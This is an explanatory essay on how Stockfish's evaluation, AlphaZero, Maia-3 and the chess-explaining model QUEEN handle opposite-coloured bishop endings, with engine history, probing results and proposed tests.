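On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). According to *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on evaluations of millions of positions, and it gained about 90 Elo points over the handwritten evaluation in two large tests. Stockfish 12, released later that year, used the network by default.

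The input to Stockfish's network contains no scale factor and no statement about opposite-coloured bishops. But the first networks could have learned the old factor from their training labels, so Stockfish is not a clean test of whether a program can discover the concept by itself.

The handwritten evaluation stayed in use for positions with a large difference in material. MJZ1977 (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, introduced this division because the handwritten code ran faster, especially in unbalanced positions. The code of Stockfish 12 implies that this had an odd consequence for the wrong rook pawn. Suppose White has a bishop and a wrong rook pawn, Black has only a king in the corner, and the last capture or pawn move was recent.

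1. The material difference is large, so Stockfish runs the handwritten evaluation.
2. The rule for rook pawns recognises the draw and reduces the score to almost zero.
3. A second check treats a score close to zero as a sign that the position may be balanced after all, and replaces it with the network's evaluation.

Stockfish 12 thus had a correct rule for this draw but discarded the result. It had no special case to keep the handwritten score in bishop endings until the developers added one in April 2021, according to the build notes in Chess Engines Diary (2021). Next Chess Move reports that in two test series of 33,232 and 159,056 games, the corrected version won 158 and 421 more games than it lost. The same note calls this draw "ubiquitous" in chess analysis, yet the margins are tiny, probably because search usually avoids the worst consequences.

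The 2022 code lacks the special case and uses the network for every position with seven or fewer pieces. Later networks may have learned to recognise the draw, or the developers may have found that the special case no longer helped the engine win games.

By then Stockfish used its handwritten evaluation only for positions with more than seven pieces and a very large material advantage. The developers removed it altogether in mid-2023. According to NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, this deleted about a quarter of the engine's code and lost roughly 2 Elo points, based on three tests of 100,000 games each. By itself the handwritten evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to *SF wiki exploration*. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it, and used a second, smaller network for positions that are easily decided.

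The network was already evaluating nearly all the endings where the rule for opposite-coloured bishops mattered, so the loss of 2 points doesn't measure what the rule was worth. Stockfish could evidently remain one of the strongest engines without the rule, but that doesn't show whether its network had learned an equivalent.

### Probing Stockfish's network

Stockfish 14.1 contained both a handwritten evaluation and a neural network one, so researchers could compare them on the same positions. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), Pálsson and Björnsson did this for 100,000 positions from a Leela Chess Zero data set. They broke the handwritten evaluation into 13 scores and used a weighted sum of these to predict the network's output.

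One of the 13, called "winnable", includes the reduction for opposite-coloured bishops. It also covers other endings that are hard to win, and small adjustments for passed pawns, pawns on both wings and king positions.

Pálsson and Björnsson used Shapley values to compare the scores' importance. A score's Shapley value is the average increase in *r*<sup>2</sup> from adding it to the prediction, over all the combinations of other scores that the prediction might already include. The table shows the six most important scores.

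| Score | Importance for the network | Importance for the handwritten evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

"Winnable" comes second for both evaluations, which suggests that the network also reduces advantages that are hard to convert. But its importance is difficult to interpret, because Stockfish calculates this score by subtracting the endgame score before all the adjustments from the score after them. In the example with a factor of 26, the reduction alone contributes 0.81 − 2.00 = −1.19, and it would contribute −2.38 if White's advantage were twice as large. The score therefore depends on who is ahead and by how much, so some of its apparent importance may be due to material.

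The overall fit is uncertain too. Pálsson and Björnsson write that the 13 scores explain less than half of the variation in the network's output, but their Shapley values for the network, which should add up to the total *r*<sup>2</sup>, add up to about 0.75. The values for the handwritten evaluation add up to 1, as they should, because that evaluation is the sum of the 13 scores.

Pálsson and Björnsson also trained linear probes on the network's input and on the activations after its first hidden layer. The probe for "winnable" was more than four times as accurate after that layer, while the probe for space hardly improved. This is consistent with the network having learned to scale advantages, which a weighted sum of the input can't do. The "winnable" probe was even more accurate in positions with fewer pieces, where the reduction matters most.

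None of this isolates opposite-coloured bishops. A network could score well on "winnable" by reducing advantages when few pawns remain, without any information about the bishops' colours. A sharper test would use only positions with one bishop on each side and train a probe to predict the scale factor instead of the change in the score.

A low probe score wouldn't show that a network has failed to learn a concept. Stockfish's handwritten king safety score explains little of the network's output, yet the network judged attacks on the king better than the handwritten code in the positions that Pálsson and Björnsson examined. They conclude that the network has a different and more effective way of evaluating king safety. The same could be true of opposite-coloured bishop endings, since the handwritten formula, 18 + 4 × (passed pawns), is a rough guide that a good network need not reproduce.

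### What players learn from books

The handwritten rules leave out much of what a strong player knows about these endings.

| Situation | What players learn | Stockfish's handwritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| One pawn against none | Almost always a draw | Multiplies the score by zero |
| Several extra pawns | Wide gaps between passed pawns help the attacker | Counts passed pawns, and later also checks for pawns on both wings |
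| Wrong rook pawn | A draw if the king reaches the corner in time | Multiplies the score by zero once the king is there |
| Queens or rooks on the board | The side with the attack benefits | Reduces the score less |

Endgame manuals also explain why these rules hold. Dvoretsky's analysis of a blockade shows which squares each bishop can guard and what goes wrong if the defender runs out of waiting moves. Stockfish's programmers sometimes recorded reasons too, but in code comments, which have no effect when the program runs. One says that a defending king in front of the pawn "cannot be driven away".

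Knowing the reason also helps a player with positions that no book covers. AlphaZero's training on fortresses hardly carried over to a family of fortresses that the researchers had left out. It would be useful to know how people do on the same positions after studying the same examples.

A manual teaches the ending with a small number of positions, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games. But AlphaZero also had to learn everything else about good play from those games. The reader of a manual usually starts with years of experience and can calculate variations from the examples. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts also learned from few examples, but they were already among the best players in the world.

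People who learn a rule from explanations can still misjudge where it applies, as Miller and Gserper's students all did. A handwritten engine makes the same kind of error whenever its programmer has left out an exception, and repeats it until someone changes the code.

### AlphaZero and the history of human play

AlphaZero learned about material before king safety, according to Kramnik's reading of the games between its saved versions. A chess teacher would find this order familiar. Neither his comments nor the probes show whether or when AlphaZero began to expect draws in opposite-coloured bishop endings.

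McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's choice of first move during training with several centuries of recorded human games. The earliest recorded players overwhelmingly began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular only later. AlphaZero, by contrast, started out about equally likely to play any of the 20 legal first moves and gradually narrowed its choice to a few.

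Part of this difference arises because a network starts with random weights and without a preferred opening, while human players pick up habits from one another. Human players also have a reason to vary their openings, since a surprised opponent may make a mistake. AlphaZero's policy head is trained to match the results of its own search, which tends to narrow its choices.

The contrast suggests that AlphaZero didn't just repeat human history faster, so the order in which people learned about endings may not carry over to a network. Players had a study of the wrong rook pawn by 1623, long before much of modern opening theory existed, but that is no reason to expect a network to learn the draw early. Such endings occur in a network's games only if the games last long enough.

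### A network with an adjustable rating

Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves, offers a way to compare players of different strengths without training a separate network for each. Monroe and colleagues gave it the ratings of both players as an input. It represents a rating *k* by mixing two learned lists of numbers, one for very weak play and one for very strong play:

**e**<sub>*k*</sub> = γ**e**<sub>weak</sub> + (1 − γ)**e**<sub>strong</sub>, where γ = (5000 − *k*)/5000.

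The mixture is 86% weak and 14% strong at a rating of 700, and half and half at 2500. The largest version predicted the move a person played in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions. The previous best was 55.9%, from a network more than four times as large that also used search.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, changed only this rating input and left all the network's settings alone. Litman took moves that attack the king and queen at once, known as forks, and removed the output of each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn. If *M*<sub>*l*</sub> is the total effect of the heads in layer *l* on the score for the move, the average depth of the calculation is

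Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *lM*<sub>*l*</sub> / Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *M*<sub>*l*</sub>.

As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved deeper at each of the 18 steps. In the eight-layer network, the total shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. A shallow head that mattered at every rating kept roughly the same influence, while deeper heads gained influence.

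The result shows that the same network computes its moves differently for stronger players, but not that it looks further ahead for them. Litman notes the resemblance to stronger human players, who tend to plan further ahead, but a layer is a stage of calculation inside the network, not a move on the board. Solutions that took three moves to reach checkmate didn't shift deeper than those that took one. Even blunders shifted by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, although they became less likely as the rating rose.

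Litman's experiments concern forks and puzzles, but the rating input would also be well suited to studying bishop endings. Maia-3 also predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Researchers could give it matched positions with same-coloured and opposite-coloured bishops, then raise the rating in steps. If strong players hold these blockades more often than beginners, the gap in draw probability between the two kinds of ending should widen as the rating rises.

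The training data might limit such a test. Monroe and colleagues used fast games and discarded the moves made after a player had fewer than 30 seconds left. Many long endings in fast games are played in that period, so Maia-3 may have been trained on relatively few of them.

### Language models that explain their moves

General language models learn from text that includes plenty of chess instruction, so they can probably state that opposite-coloured bishop endings are often drawn. This doesn't show that they use the rule when they judge a position. Stockfish's network, by contrast, can evaluate a position but can't explain its evaluation.

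The closest recent evidence comes from QUEEN, a model built to play well and explain its moves. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a network from Leela Chess Zero to a small language model. They first trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a certain square. They then trained QUEEN on explanations that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrote for up to 15,000 positions.

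QUEEN then improved over seven rounds of training:

1. It explained a position and proposed three promising moves.
2. It explained the positions after each of those moves.
3. Another language model combined these explanations into a new one for the original position.
4. Bhaskar and colleagues discarded new explanations whose moves were illegal or worse according to Stockfish, and trained QUEEN on the rest.

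The table compares QUEEN with three general models. A mistake is a move that lowers the expected winning percentage by at least ten points. The last column rates explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they used chess concepts properly and avoided false statements.

| Model | Estimated rating | First moves without a mistake | Use of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 2.76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 3.30 |
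| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 2.94 |

QUEEN played much better than the general models but was the worst of the four at describing chess concepts, so playing well and explaining well are evidently separate abilities, at least in these models. The playing ratings come from only 32 games per model, although the gaps are large. The concept scores are less reliable because GPT-5.6-Sol judged the explanations and gave its own the highest score. However, a bias towards its own explanations wouldn't explain why it also scored Gemini's above QUEEN's.

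An explanation may also have little to do with how the model chose its move. In one example from Bhaskar and colleagues, QUEEN names the best move near the start and gives the supporting analysis afterwards. They checked whether QUEEN was merely copying Leela's preferred move and adding a justification. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's in 53.8% of 1,000 positions with at least five good moves. That makes plain copying unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the stated reasons determined the choice.

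Stockfish's retired handwritten evaluation is too weak for a modern engine, but its features can still be used to explain such an engine's moves. Bhaskar and colleagues trained another version of QUEEN whose first explanations came from templates filled in with those features instead of from GPT-5.6-Sol. After the first four stages of training, this version was rated 2497, compared with 2346 for the original at the same point.

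These tests mix many kinds of positions, so they don't show whether a model applies the rule about opposite-coloured bishops. A more direct test would ask the model to evaluate matched pairs of positions and explain its evaluations, and would use a tablebase for the correct results. A model that mentions the drawing tendency but still evaluates the position as two pawns better for White has recited the rule without applying it. If its evaluation moves towards a draw only when the bishops are on opposite colours, it is responding to the right feature, even if its explanation doesn't mention them.
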